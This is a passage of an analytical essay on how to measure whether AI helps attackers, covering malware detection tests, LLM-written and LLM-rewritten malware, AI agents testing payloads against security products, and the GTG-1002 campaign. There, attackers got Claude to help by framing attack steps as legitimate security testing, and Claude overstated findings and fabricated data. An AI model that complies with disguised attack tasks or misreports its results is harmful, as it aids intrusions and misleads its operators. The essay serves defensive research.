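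The tester should also report false alarms, since a scanner that flags every file has a detection rate of 100%. In the March test, the products raised between 2 and 54 false alarms each. Panda raised the most but had the lowest detection rates in scans, so a product that raises more false alarms doesn't necessarily detect more malware.

False alarms are a particular concern with AI-written malware because so much harmless software is now AI-written too. A product that flagged patterns typical of AI-written code would catch AI-written malware but also block a lot of legitimate software. The behaviour of AI agents already causes similar false alarms. The security company Sophos (2026) found that in June 2026 harmless AI coding agents were triggering its blocking rules on customers' Windows machines, because some of their actions resemble an intruder's. A good test therefore needs both malware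 and harmless programs, with AI-written and human-written examples of each. If a product flags AI-written programs more often than human-written ones in both the harmful and the harmless sets, it is probably reacting to the authorship.

### What a VirusTotal count means

Most of the public detection figures for AI malware are VirusTotal counts, not results from tests like these. *AI Autopsy* (O'Flaherty, 2025), the Assured Intelligence article behind some of the "easily detected" claims, reports two of these counts. More than a third of leading scanners flagged PROMPTLOCK, and more than half flagged QUIETVAULT.

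Going by those counts, almost two thirds of scanners may not have flagged the first program, and almost half may not have flagged the second. How many victims that exposes depends on which products they run. If 25 of 70 scanners flag a file, those 25 might protect 80% of the computers that the attacker is targeting, or only 5% if they are obscure products.

Scanners vary widely in how much malware they catch. Haq and colleagues found that 9 of 87 scanners caught over 95% of samples on average across the 20 most common malware families, while the median scanner caught 72%. Zhu and colleagues found that some scanners tend to give the same results as one another, so ten detections may amount to fewer than ten independent results.

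VirusTotal advises against using its counts to compare products, and calls antivirus testing with the service "a bad idea". One reason it gives, besides the differences in configuration described earlier, is that some of its scanners are built for desktops and others for the edge of a company's network. Vendors can make the network scanners more aggressive, because their false alarms are less visible to users.

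Detection counts are more useful for comparing two groups of files that the same scanners check on the same day, since some of the distortions then affect both groups alike. PROMPTLOCK had no such comparison. The ordinary samples in the study by Haq and colleagues started at 64%, so "more than a third" isn't obviously a high count for PROMPTLOCK.

### MalGEN and the samples that no scanner flagged

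MalGEN is a system that has language models plan, code and assemble malware as separate tasks in an isolated laboratory. In *MalGEN*, Saha and Shukla (2025) gave each of eight open models 120 descriptions of malicious goals, once for Windows and once for Linux. Of the 1,920 attempts, 977 (51%) produced a program that could run. The models were small, with at most 7 billion parameters, so the failure rate is weak evidence of what larger models can do.

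VirusTotal's scanners rarely flagged the 977 programs. On average, between 3.8% and 7.1% of scanners flagged a program, depending on the model, and 45.7% of the programs were not flagged by any scanner. Among the rest, the average works out to under 9%.

The measured detection rate depends on how many scanners must flag a file before it counts as detected. Fifty of the papers that Zhu and colleagues reviewed count a file as malicious if at least one scanner flags it. By that rule, VirusTotal detected 54% of the MalGEN programs. But a user with one scanner, picked at random, would have been warned about 5% of the programs on average.

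Comparing the 5% detection rate with the 64% reported by Haq and colleagues isn't a fair measure of how evasive the MalGEN programs are. People had already found the MalwareBazaar samples and submitted them as malware, whereas no one had seen the MalGEN programs before. Saha and Shukla don't report VirusTotal results for new human-written malware, which might also have evaded detection, or for harmless programs packaged in the same way. Their result shows that scanners miss a lot of new code from language models, but not that they miss it because a model wrote it.

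It's also unclear how many of the programs are effective malware. Saha and Shukla argue that low detection doesn't make them benign, because all 977 showed at least three kinds of activity from the ATT&CK catalogue when run in a sandbox. But the most common kinds include looking up system information and listing files, which plenty of ordinary software does. It is also a little suspicious that every program qualified. The models wrote scripts, which a standard tool then packaged as standalone programs, and the packaging could account for some of the activity. Running a few harmless scripts through the same tool would have shown whether it did.

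The sandboxes also had no network connection. A program meant to send stolen documents to a server couldn't do so, and the study can't show that it would have succeeded on a victim's computer. Most of the 977 programs probably run and do something, and some would probably work as malware, but nobody knows what share of the unflagged 45.7% would. The scanners may have been right not to flag some of those programs.

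Saha and Shukla also tested detection by behaviour. They trained seven standard machine-learning classifiers on records of what known malware and harmless programs do when they run, then applied them to the MalGEN programs. The classifiers caught 63% to 76% of these, which is lower than the 84% to 93% they caught of the known malware held back for testing, but far above the 5% for scanners on VirusTotal. This fits the AV-Comparatives results, where running the samples exposed most of what scanning had missed.

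However, the classifiers are a poor stand-in for a commercial product. Their published precision and recall imply that they wrongly flagged roughly 5% to 14% of the harmless programs in the original test. That rate would be too high for a working computer, and a product tuned to raise fewer false alarms would probably catch less malware.

### LLMalMorph and rewritten malware

*LLMalMorph* (2025) tests a different use of AI, rewriting existing malware. The researchers compiled ten known Windows malware programs from source code, and between 59% and 83% of VirusTotal's scanners flagged each one. They then had an open model with 22 billion parameters rewrite parts of the code, which produced 618 variants. Each variant can be compared with its human-written original, a comparison that MalGEN lacks. The researchers scanned everything three times and averaged the results.

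Scanners flagged 449 of the variants, or 73% of them, less often than the originals. For the simplest program, which was 230 lines long, the average detection rate fell by 31 percentage points, from 72% to 41%. For four others, it fell by about 10 to 15 points. For some of the rest, including two well-known kinds of ransomware, it hardly changed.

The researchers then checked whether the less-detected variants still worked. They compared the sequence of requests each variant made to Windows with the original program's sequence, and required a match of at least 96%. Depending on the program, between 19.6% and 85.7% of the variants passed.

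The share of less-detected variants that kept the original program's behaviour varied by program. It was 75% for the simplest program, so most of the improvement there is probably real. For the ransomware Conti it was 19.6%, so about four in five of the apparent successes may have come from damaging the program. Some variants that failed the check may still have been usable, because the researchers deliberately set a high threshold. Detection rates alone would not have shown this difference between programs.

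Two further details limit what the results show about uplift. A researcher with expertise in the field repaired the variants that didn't compile, so the success isn't the model's alone. The researchers also ran an existing tool, which alters finished programs without a language model, on four of the ten samples, and it did nearly as well. The AI-written variants had average detection rates about 2 to 6 points lower than the tool's for three samples and about 2 points higher for the fourth. The comparison is rough, because the tool made only one variant of each sample and was aimed at a different kind of detector. Still, uplift is the improvement over what an attacker could already do, and the 31-point drop doesn't measure that.

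### Repeated attempts

Detection rates describe a single try, and attackers can try again. If a product stops each payload with probability $d$, and the tries are independent, then the chance that at least one of $n$ payloads passes is

$$P(\text{at least one passes}) = 1 - d^{\,n}$$

At a detection rate of 95%, 20 tries give 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

| Chance of stopping each try | Chance that at least one of 20 passes |
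|---|---|
| 95% | 64% |
| 99% | 18% |
| 99.9% | 2% |

The last few percentage points of detection therefore matter much more than they seem to.

But repeated tries against the same target are rarely independent, partly because payloads from the same attacker tend to share weaknesses. In an extreme case, 95% of targets have a product that detects everything the attacker makes, and the other 5% have a product that detects none of it. The average detection rate is still 95%, but 20 tries against a random target have a 5% chance of succeeding at least once, the same as one try. Depending on how similar the payloads are, a 95% detection rate can mean anything from a 5% to a 64% chance of success in 20 tries.

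The other reason is that a failed try can warn the defender, though a security team that ignores its alerts loses most of this advantage. Suppose each stopped payload has a 20% chance of leading the team to shut the attacker out for good. The attacker then makes a second try only 76% of the time (the 95% chance that the first fails times the 80% chance that it doesn't lead to a shutout) and a third only 58% of the time. The chance of success within 20 tries falls from 64% to 21%, or to under 10% if half of the stopped payloads lead to a shutout.

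An attacker who sends the 20 payloads to 20 different organisations runs less of this risk, because one organisation's security team doesn't normally warn the other 19. Their security vendors might warn them, if the vendors share the sample quickly enough.

### A criminal's testing lab

Attackers prefer to test their malware in private, and in May 2026 Sophos found one who had automated the process. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) describes around a dozen AI agents that wrote malware, tested it against security products and revised it, with a human reviewing the work. The attacker had set up one virtual machine with Sophos software, one with a rival's product and one with no EDR software. The third machine was a control, like one a careful researcher would use, so the attacker could tell whether a payload that failed on the other two was broken or had been blocked.

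Sophos estimates that the agents compressed weeks of work into days. This is the most direct claim of uplift in the case, but its analysts had no comparable human team to time. In their own records, the agents reported near-universal success against the products, but Sophos says the evidence didn't fully support this. Sophos has an interest in that question because its own product was one of the targets. Still, an AI agent's report that its malware works is weak evidence, and so is an attacker's boast based on that report.

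Help Net Security's *Sophos uncovers AI-powered malware lab built for EDR evasion* (2026) reports that the investigation began when payloads from a testing directory set off alerts on an unusual machine in a customer's network. The attacker's failed attempts to evade detection thus alerted the defender while the malware was still being tested. Sophos later linked the same operator to ransomware and data theft, so the discovery didn't prevent those attacks.

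Laboratory detection rates are harder to apply to real attacks when attackers test their malware against security products first. If an attacker writes 100 payloads, tests them all against the target's product and sends only the five that the product misses, a researcher who tested the whole batch would report a detection rate of 95%. The target could learn almost nothing from that rate about how likely its product is to catch the five it receives. The product might still catch some of them, because the vendor may have updated it since the attacker's test or because the payloads behave differently on a real network.

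## Measuring how much AI malware reaches real targets

We need records of real attacks to learn which malware attackers actually send and what happens when it arrives, because laboratory tests can't show either. Security products collect telemetry from customers' machines, investigators reconstruct break-ins, and AI providers keep logs of what people ask their models to do. Each source covers a different part of the attack chain and leaves out a lot.

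### Unit 42's search for 405 files

Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) uses telemetry from customers' computers that run Cortex XDR, Palo Alto Networks' EDR software. The team gathered 405 file hashes from VirusTotal, published research and WildFire, the company's sandbox service. It included any file in which AI played a part in how the malware worked, reached victims or was branded. The team then searched for each hash in the telemetry.

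Twelve of the 405 files, or 3.0%, had appeared on one of those computers, and all 12 raised alerts. WildFire's records, which also cover files that company firewalls forward for analysis, contained roughly 15 to 20 of the hashes, or about 4%. Unit 42 found no evidence that the others had reached a customer.

Most of those others were prototypes, security tests or AI-branded malware. Prototypes were the largest group, though Unit 42 doesn't give a number for each. Many of the prototypes could only attack the machine they ran on or a private network, and some demanded ransom to a Bitcoin address from which nobody can recover money. The security tests came from companies checking whether their defences would catch AI malware they had read about, so the same organisation often uploaded the same file several times during business hours.

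Verbose debug logging is a doubtful sign that malware is a prototype. Unit 42 says no real attacker would leave it switched on, but Hive0163 used Slopoly, which logs thoroughly, in a real ransomware attack. Some of the "prototypes" may therefore have been criminals' unfinished work, though this doesn't affect the count of 12, which comes from telemetry.

The 12 files belong to five families, and their links to AI vary a lot.

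| Family | Files | Link to AI, according to Unit 42 |
|---|---|---|
| FunkSec, ransomware | 8 | Several researchers think a language model wrote part of it |
| Recipe Lister, a fake recipe app containing a backdoor | 1 | Unit 42 calls it a "trojanized AI application" |
| Oyster, a backdoor inside a fake Dropbox installer | 1 | Attackers use AI to write this kind of delivery code |
| Rhadamanthys, which steals information | 1 | Arrived through a chain of infection that used AI |
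| A file posing as part of the antivirus product 360 Total Security | 1 | Arrived alongside AI-branded lures |

Unit 42 counts seven FunkSec variants in its text but lists hashes for eight. The list is probably right, because seven variants would make the total 11, not 12.

FunkSec is the only family for which Unit 42 cites an assessment that a model wrote the malware's own code. For Oyster, it describes how attackers use AI in general but doesn't say how it knows that they did so here. The "3%" therefore covers files with some connection to AI, and the share for AI-written malware could be higher or lower.

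A count of files also doesn't show how far each one spread. Recipe Lister reached more than 50 organisations and set off over 9,600 alerts, more than any other file in the collection, yet it counts as one file out of 405. Estimating harm requires knowing how many computers each file reached and what it did there.

FunkSec's developer compiled seven builds in the first six days of January 2025, and Unit 42 argues that this shows AI speeding up development. We can't tell from the number of builds whether AI saved any time, because a programmer can compile a new build after changing one line, and many do so several times a day. We would need to know how much changed between builds and how fast this developer worked before using AI.

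### What 12 out of 12 shows

A perfect score on a small sample is compatible with a mediocre product. If a product detects a share $d$ of all samples, and the samples are independent, the chance that it detects all 12 is $d^{12}$. The one-sided 95% lower bound is the value of $d$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$d^{12} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad d = 0.05^{1/12} \approx 78\%$$

So a product that misses more than a fifth of such files could still have produced Unit 42's result with a little luck.

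But the 12 files aren't independent, because the eight FunkSec files share a codebase. It's better to count families, and with five of them the bound drops to 0.05^(1/5), or 55%.

| Unit counted | Number, all detected | Lower bound on detection |
|---|---|---|
| Files | 12 | 78% |
| Families | 5 | 55% |
| Families with code attributed to a model | 1 | 5% |

The last row is the relevant one for AI-written malware, but it provides almost no evidence about its detection rate. Showing that the rate is at least 99% would take 299 independent samples, all of them detected.

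These bounds also assume that the samples were drawn at random from the malware that customers face, which they weren't. The bounds describe only the uncertainty that would remain if the study were otherwise ideal.

Unit 42's table records only whether each file raised alerts, so a file could run unnoticed on nine computers, raise an alert on the tenth and still count as one of the 12 successes. Unit 42 also says that the company's products blocked every sample, and that Recipe Lister never ran successfully on a protected computer. For FunkSec, however, it says that the software raised an alert for every variant "that executed on an endpoint", which suggests that some variants at least started to run, though Unit 42 doesn't say how far they got.

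### What the search would have missed

The endpoint records run from December 2024 to June 2025, so the newest were almost 14 months old when Unit 42 published the study. They end before Ukraine identified PROMPTSTEAL in July 2025, Google first saw HONESTCUE in September and VoidLink's developer wrote the earliest known plan for it in November. Unit 42 doesn't say when it collected the 405 hashes. If some of the files first appeared after June 2025, they could not have appeared in the records, and including them makes the 3% too low.

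The collection could also contain only files that somebody had already found suspicious. Suppose 100 AI-written programs reach customers' computers, security software catches 60, and nobody notices the other 40. A researcher can collect only those 60 and will measure a detection rate of 100%.

The study is only partly circular, because EDR software also records files that it doesn't flag at the time. Unit 42's search could therefore have found a program that ran on a customer's computer without an alert and that another company exposed months later. It found none, which is some evidence in the product's favour. But Unit 42 took some of the hashes from WildFire reports, so it chose the samples partly by using Palo Alto Networks' own products, which then got a perfect score on them.

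Searching for exact hashes also misses every altered copy. This is a bigger problem if attackers use AI to generate new code for each victim. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes a group with apparent links to Russian intelligence whose AI agents checked whether security products recognised its malware, and rebuilt it if they did. A hash of the malware from one victim might not match the copy on the next victim's computer. Unit 42 could reduce the problem by searching for similar code or behaviour, but it would get more false matches.

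Unit 42 says about 97% of the samples "exist only in sandboxes and on VirusTotal", but its records cover only its own company's customers. If 5% of organisations are customers, an attacker who hits 10 organisations at random has a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of missing every customer. For an attacker who hits 100, the chance is below 1%. The search would therefore probably catch mass campaigns like Recipe Lister but could easily miss attacks on a few chosen targets, which are often more serious.

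Palo Alto Networks is also evaluating its own product, in an article that recommends it to readers. That doesn't make the result wrong, but outsiders can't check much of it because the telemetry is private and Unit 42 published hashes for the 12 samples that reached customers but not for the other 393.

A success rate is the number of successes divided by the number of attempts, and nobody tried to attack anyone with most of the 405 files, some of which were conference demonstrations. The 12 files out of 405 therefore don't measure how often AI malware succeeds, though *AI Speeds Up Malware Development, Not Its Success Rate*, a SecurityWeek article (Kovacs, 2026), cites them as evidence for the claim in its title. Unit 42 also didn't run the same search for human-written malware. Public collections contain many old, broken and experimental files that people wrote by hand, and perhaps only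 3% of those would turn up on customers' computers either.

The study does support two narrower conclusions. A count of AI malware on VirusTotal greatly overstates how much of it this company's customers encountered in early 2025, and a good EDR product could detect the few known files that did reach them.

### Organisations without such software

Organisations that don't run EDR software send no telemetry to EDR vendors and are easier to attack. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, call firms that lag far behind good security practice "trailing-edge organizations". They cite a UK government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, 40% used two-factor login and 19% had given staff any security training in the past year. They also cite industry research suggesting that many companies don't run standard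 intrusion-detection software.

Leaving these organisations out can make a large difference. Suppose that 60% of an attacker's targets run EDR software that stops 99% of payloads, and the other 40% have basic protection that stops 70%. The overall pass rate is

$$0.6 \times 0.01 + 0.4 \times 0.30 = 12.6\%$$

The EDR vendor sees a pass rate of 1%, but about 95% of the successful payloads (12 of the 12.6 percentage points) get through at organisations it knows nothing about. These shares are hypothetical, but the vendor's figure will understate the overall pass rate whenever its customers are better protected than other organisations.

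Murphy and Stone's main argument is about which organisations attackers bother with. Skilled attackers are scarce and their time is expensive, so a small company with terrible security may be safe because robbing it isn't worth the effort. In a simple version of the argument, an attack is worthwhile if

$$p \times v > c$$

where $p$ is the chance of success, $v$ is what the attacker gains from a success and $c$ is the cost of trying. If an attack on a small firm has a 10% chance of yielding $5,000, it is worth $500 on average. An attacker who has to spend $2,000 worth of time on it will go elsewhere. If AI brings the cost down to $200, the attack becomes profitable even though the malware is no better than before.

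In that case, AI would help attackers only by enabling more attacks on organisations with weak defences. Detection rates at well-defended companies would not change, and an EDR vendor could still accurately report that its product stops every attack.

Murphy and Stone don't count AI-assisted attacks, so this prediction still needs testing. They also assume that models will keep improving and that criminals can get them to help with attacks. And cheaper attacks don't guarantee more profit. The WannaCry ransomware of 2017, one of their examples, infected hundreds of thousands of computers and caused more than $4 billion in losses, but its operators received only about $250,000. Criminals who can't turn access into money may not want more access. But an attack can still do its victims enormous harm when it earns its operators little.

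To test the prediction, researchers would need to sample the organisations that vendors don't cover. They could survey small businesses about successful attacks, or install monitoring at a random selection of them. Either would cost more than querying a company's existing database.

### Incident-response records

When an organisation discovers a break-in, it may hire investigators to work out how the attackers got in, what they did and what they took. The investigators' incident-response records cover things that a malware scan can't, such as how long the attackers stayed and whether they got paid. They also cover victims that had no EDR software, or whose software failed. IBM X-Force found Slopoly during such an investigation.

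The main weakness of these records is that they leave out most failed attacks. Nobody hires investigators for an attack that a spam filter stopped, so the records will show a high share of successes even if attackers rarely succeed. They also leave out victims who never noticed the attack or couldn't afford investigators, which probably excludes many of Murphy and Stone's organisations again.

It is also hard to tell from the victim's side whether attackers used AI, because using a model to pick the target or write the phishing email may leave no trace on the victim's network. The security company Volexity concluded in October 2025 that a group it tracks as UTA0388 used language models. According to the passage quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*, Volexity considered the group's nonsensical decisions together with the pace and variety of its campaigns,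 and accepted that no single piece of evidence was conclusive. This approach is sensible, but a careful attacker who used AI without making nonsensical decisions would be harder to spot.

Such misclassification hides uplift. Suppose an investigation firm handles 200 cases, in 80 of which the attackers used AI, and AI cuts the average time from break-in to theft from ten days to five. If investigators recognise the AI in only 20 of the 80, their "no AI" group has 180 cases, 60 of which did involve AI. The average for that group is

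$$\frac{120 \times 10 + 60 \times 5}{180} \approx 8.3 \text{ days}$$

The investigators would report that AI saves 3.3 days, when it really saves five. They would also report that 10% of attacks involved AI, when the true figure is 40%. It would help if they recorded cases without visible signs of AI as "unknown" and kept them out of the comparison group unless there was positive evidence that the attackers had worked without it. (Such evidence is rare, so in practice the comparison group might have to come from attacks before 2023.)

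### What AI providers can see

AI providers can see from their logs what an attacker asked for, what the model produced, and which steps of the attack the model carried out. The logs also include projects that failed before any victim was involved.

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It matched each account's activity to the ATT&CK catalogue and found 13,873 instances of 482 techniques. Of the accounts, 560 (67%) had used Claude to develop malware, but only 54 (6.5%) had used it to move between machines inside a victim's network.

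Those percentages cover only accounts that Anthropic noticed and that the researchers then selected because they had enough detail to classify. They leave out people who used other companies' models, ran open models on their own computers, or used Claude discreetly enough to escape notice.

Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The share scoring medium or higher rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second. They interpret this as a sign that AI is helping attackers carry out more sophisticated operations, but acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase. The score is also a poor measure of success because it adds together the attacker's profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact, so somebody who builds working malware and never uses it can score highly. The researchers say the scores don't predict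 whether an attack will succeed.

Anthropic banned at least 560 accounts that were developing malware, while Unit 42 found 12 AI-linked files on its customers' computers. The difference between these counts doesn't show that almost none of the malware reaches real targets, because the two periods overlap only from March to June 2025, an account can produce many files or none, and nobody has checked whether any of Unit 42's files came from Anthropic's banned accounts.

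Stolen API keys make the logs harder to interpret. An API key is a kind of password that programs use to connect to a commercial model, and it identifies the paying customer. In its 2026 report, Anthropic describes a politically motivated hacker who ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. The logs linked the activity to the customers who owned the keys, and the attacker deliberately blended in with their normal traffic. Counting accounts would therefore give the wrong number of attackers and probably misidentify them.

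### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

The best-known case from a provider's logs is a spying campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025. Anthropic attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it named GTG-1002. It reported in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) that the group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

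The attackers built a framework around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. An operator chose a target, and the framework split the attack into small jobs for several copies of Claude, presenting each job as legitimate security testing. The copies mapped networks, looked for weaknesses, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data, while humans approved the major steps.

| Task | Time Claude worked | Time the operator worked |
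|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting a weakness | 1–4 hours | 2–10 minutes |
| Extracting and sorting data from a database | 2–6 hours | 5–20 minutes |

Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work overall. In a shorter summary, it estimates that humans made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign.

Those figures measure the share of steps done by AI, which is different from uplift. Uplift depends on how the group would have fared without AI, using the scripts and scanners that already automated much of this work, and the figures don't show that.

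The closest thing to a baseline is an estimate by Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. He estimates that the campaign would have taken a team of about ten people without AI. An operator who does 10% of the work can in principle do the work of ten people, and one who does 20% can do the work of five, so his estimate corresponds to the top of Anthropic's range. It leaves out the people who built the framework, which Klein called the hardest part and "human intensive". That effort could cancel much of the saving if the framework were used for only one campaign, but it would hardly matter if spread over dozens.

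We can't learn much from the number of successes either. If "a handful" means five, the group breached about 17% of its targets, with a 95% confidence interval from 6% to 35%. Nobody knows what the group would have achieved against the same 30 organisations without Claude. It might have breached just as many, but more slowly, or it might have had time to try only ten.

Claude also made mistakes that slowed the attackers down. It often overstated its findings and sometimes fabricated data, claiming to have passwords that didn't work or presenting public information as important discoveries. The operators had to check its results. Anthropic doesn't say how long this took, though any estimate of uplift should account for it.

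The case is important for counting AI malware because the group used hardly any malware. It relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools that security testers use every day. A search like Unit 42's would find no suspicious AI-written file on the victims' systems, because the AI was used to operate ordinary tools.

### Criticism of Anthropic's account

Anthropic's report met with a lot of scepticism. BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025) reports that some researchers called it made up or overstated.

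The most damaging criticism is that outsiders can't check Anthropic's account. A security company that reports an attack normally publishes indicators of compromise, such as the internet addresses and file hashes that the attackers used, so that others can search their own networks for them. Anthropic published none. The British security researcher Kevin Beaumont complained about this, and a critic quoted by The Stack listed what was missing, including the names of the tools, the kind of information stolen and a mapping to ATT&CK. Klein told CyberScoop that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with partners. Those indicators help the partners defend themselves but don't let anyone else verify the 80% to 90% figure. Guru and colleagues later disclosed that GTG-1002 had used 30 ATT&CK techniques, which addresses only one of the complaints.

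Beaumont also said that existing products detect the techniques involved. He may well be right, but the group still got into several large organisations, so detection there was missing or came too late, or nobody acted on it.

Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the campaign but pointed out that we don't know which tasks AI sped up compared with standard tools. I don't think Anthropic's report answers this baseline question.

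Other objections are weaker. Dan Tentler of the security firm Phobos Group, quoted in TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*, refused to believe that the models give attackers what they want 90% of the time when they don't do so for others. But Anthropic's figure measures the AI's share of the work, not how often Claude complied. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of frightening people to get open models regulated out of existence. Anthropic does have an interest in how the public sees AI risk, as does Meta as a competitor that releases open models, but these interests don't establish what happened.

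Some of the published numbers were wrong. Anthropic originally reported thousands of requests per second in its summary, then corrected this a day later to thousands of requests, often several per second. CyberScoop wrote at the start of its article that the group breached at least 30 organisations, but Anthropic had said the group targeted about 30 and got into a few. Using CyberScoop's figure would overstate the number of victims several times over.

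### Linking AI misuse to attacks

Measuring uplift in real attacks requires combining what a provider knows about the attacker's requests to the model with what an investigator knows about the harm to the victim. Guru and colleagues contributed results to Verizon's 2026 Data Breach Investigations Report, and Anthropic exchanges indicators with its partners, but neither arrangement gives researchers a public record of an attack from the first prompt to the damage.

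Public databases don't supply the missing evidence either. The AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm involving AI, has an entry for GTG-1002, but the entry consists of press articles, including the one from BleepingComputer. Those articles are mostly based on the same Anthropic report, so having many of them doesn't provide independent confirmation.

A useful record would have one entry per campaign, because a count of hashes or accounts can include the same attacker hundreds of times. Each entry would need at least the following.

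| Information | Who usually has it |
|---|---|
| Dates, internet addresses and file hashes for matching the two sides | Providers and investigators |
| The model used, and the steps it carried out | Providers |
| The evidence for AI use, and how strong it is | Providers and investigators |
| Every known target, including those where the attack failed | Security vendors, and sometimes providers |
| The victim's defences, including having none | Investigators |
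| What the attackers stole or damaged | Victims and investigators |

The record would also need to cover attacks without AI, logged in the same way, as a baseline. Groups that were active before they adopted AI are one promising source. Anthropic says that its evidence on the Russian group that rebuilt its malware fits public reporting that links the group to Midnight Blizzard, which other companies have tracked for years. If the record covered that group's operations before and after it adopted AI, researchers could compare how many organisations it broke into each month. The comparison would be imperfect, because a war or a bigger budget could also change the numbers, but it would be better than a provider's guess.

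Matched records would even allow a rough estimate of the attacks that nobody has linked to AI. Suppose that providers know of 60 attacks that used AI, investigators have separately identified 40, and 12 appear on both lists. The investigators found 12 of the providers' 60, or 20%. If they find the same share of all AI-assisted attacks, then their 40 are 20% of the total, and the total is 200:

$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 \times n_2}{m} = \frac{60 \times 40}{12} = 200$$

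This method, which biologists use to count fish, assumes that being on one list doesn't make an attack more likely to be on the other. That is doubtful here because clumsy attackers are easier for everybody to catch, which would make the overlap too large and the estimate too low. Missed matches make the estimate too high. If the two sides fail to recognise half of their shared cases, the overlap falls to six and the estimate doubles to 400.

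Companies have reasons not to contribute. Victims fear lawsuits and embarrassment, providers must protect the privacy of innocent users, and security vendors sell the same information to their customers. An independent body that receives the details in confidence and publishes only totals might overcome some of these objections. It would need access to failures as well as successes, and the power to check what the companies send.

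## Trials that compare people with and without AI

Uplift is the difference between how well a person carries out an attack with AI and how well the same person would do it without AI. Even a complete record of a real attack shows only one of these results, because a person can attempt an attack for the first time only once. In a randomised controlled trial, researchers instead recruit volunteers, randomly choose who may use AI, give everyone the same tasks and compare the two groups' results.

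Chance matters because people who choose AI for themselves differ from people who don't. They may be more skilled, or keener, or so inexperienced that they can't manage without it. A coin toss ignores all of this, including differences that the researchers never thought to measure. On average, then, the two groups would have done equally well without AI, and so

$$E[Y \mid \text{assigned AI}] - E[Y \mid \text{assigned no AI}] = E[Y_{\text{AI}}] - E[Y_0]$$

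The trial measures the left side of the equation, and the right side is the average uplift. In any single trial, more of the better hackers may land in one group by chance, so researchers report confidence intervals. The equation holds only for the people, tasks and models in the trial. Because the participants are volunteers and not criminals, the trial gives only indirect evidence about AI's effect on crime.

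### The RAND trial

RAND's trial for the UK AI Security Institute applied this method to hacking. Between September 2025 and January 2026, Aguirre and colleagues had 157 people work on capture-the-flag (CTF) exercises and gave half the participants access to AI. In these exercises, the solver breaks into a prepared system to retrieve a hidden token. The exercises formed three attack chains and covered network operations, exploiting operating systems, and finding and exploiting software flaws. Participants had eight hours, according to Sperisen and colleagues.

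The models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants used them as chatbots, so a person had to ask the right question, understand the answer and carry out the step. The trial measured how much good advice from a chatbot helps people. RAND's later retest with AI agents, which carry out the steps themselves, had very different results.

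AI access generally made no statistically significant difference to whether participants completed whole chains. On the easiest chain, though, the estimated gain was 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for technical participants, some of whom had a background in cybersecurity.

Aguirre and colleagues call the novices' larger gains on the first questions of each chain "onboarding" uplift, because AI seems to have given people some basic skills, or the motivation to carry on, rather than helping equally at every step. They advise AI developers to keep developing advanced cyber capabilities but avoid enabling new would-be attackers. They also advise companies to patch known vulnerabilities and prepare for more persistent attackers, and regulators to make developers report the uplift their models may provide. Patching would be good advice whatever the trial had found, but the advice to developers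 depends more on the novices' results, and Aguirre and colleagues claim only "limited evidence" that novices gained more than others.

### What a null result rules out

It is easy to misread "not significant" as "no effect". Whether a trial can detect an effect depends on its statistical power, the chance of getting a significant result when an effect of a given size really exists. For a yes-or-no outcome such as completing a chain, the number of people needed in each group for 80% power is roughly

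$$n \approx 7.85 \times \frac{p_0(1-p_0) + p_1(1-p_1)}{(p_1 - p_0)^2}$$

where $p_0$ is the share who succeed without AI and $p_1$ the share who succeed with it. (The 7.85 comes from the usual 5% significance level and the target of 80% power.) Because the formula squares the difference, detecting an effect half as large takes about four times as many people.

Suppose that 20% of people complete a chain without AI.

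| True gain from AI | People needed in each group for 80% power | Power with 78 in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 1,091 | 11% |
| 10 points | 290 | 31% |
| 15 points | 135 | 57% |
| 20 points | 79 | 80% |

With about 78 people in each group, the RAND trial could reliably detect only gains of 20 percentage points or more. If AI raised the success rate from 20% to 30%, there would be 50% more successful attackers, but a trial of this size would miss that increase about 70% of the time.

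The novices' 18-point gain is even less certain, because only some of the participants were novices. If half were novices, 39 with AI and 39 without, and AI raised their completion rate from 20% to 38%, the 95% confidence interval for the gain would be −2 to 38 points. AI might have done nothing for them or nearly tripled the number who succeeded. The 13-point difference between the novices' gain and the technical participants' 5-point gain is less certain still, because it combines the errors of both estimates. On similar assumptions, its 95% confidence interval runs from about −14 to 40 points.

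A null result should be reported with its uncertainty interval. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) found no significant effect of AI on how many novices completed a sequence of laboratory tasks. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but the interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the true effect could be anything from a large reduction to more than a doubling.

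Other uplift studies often have the same problem. The 16 that Paskov and colleagues discussed in their interviews had a median sample of 110 people. With a yes-or-no outcome and a baseline of 20% again, two groups of 55 have 80% power only for gains of about 24 percentage points or more. We should therefore expect many null results from studies of that size even if AI gives people modest help. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, researchers should state which effects their experiment does and doesn't have the power to detect, and hacking trials need the same rule.

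### Tasks that almost nobody finishes

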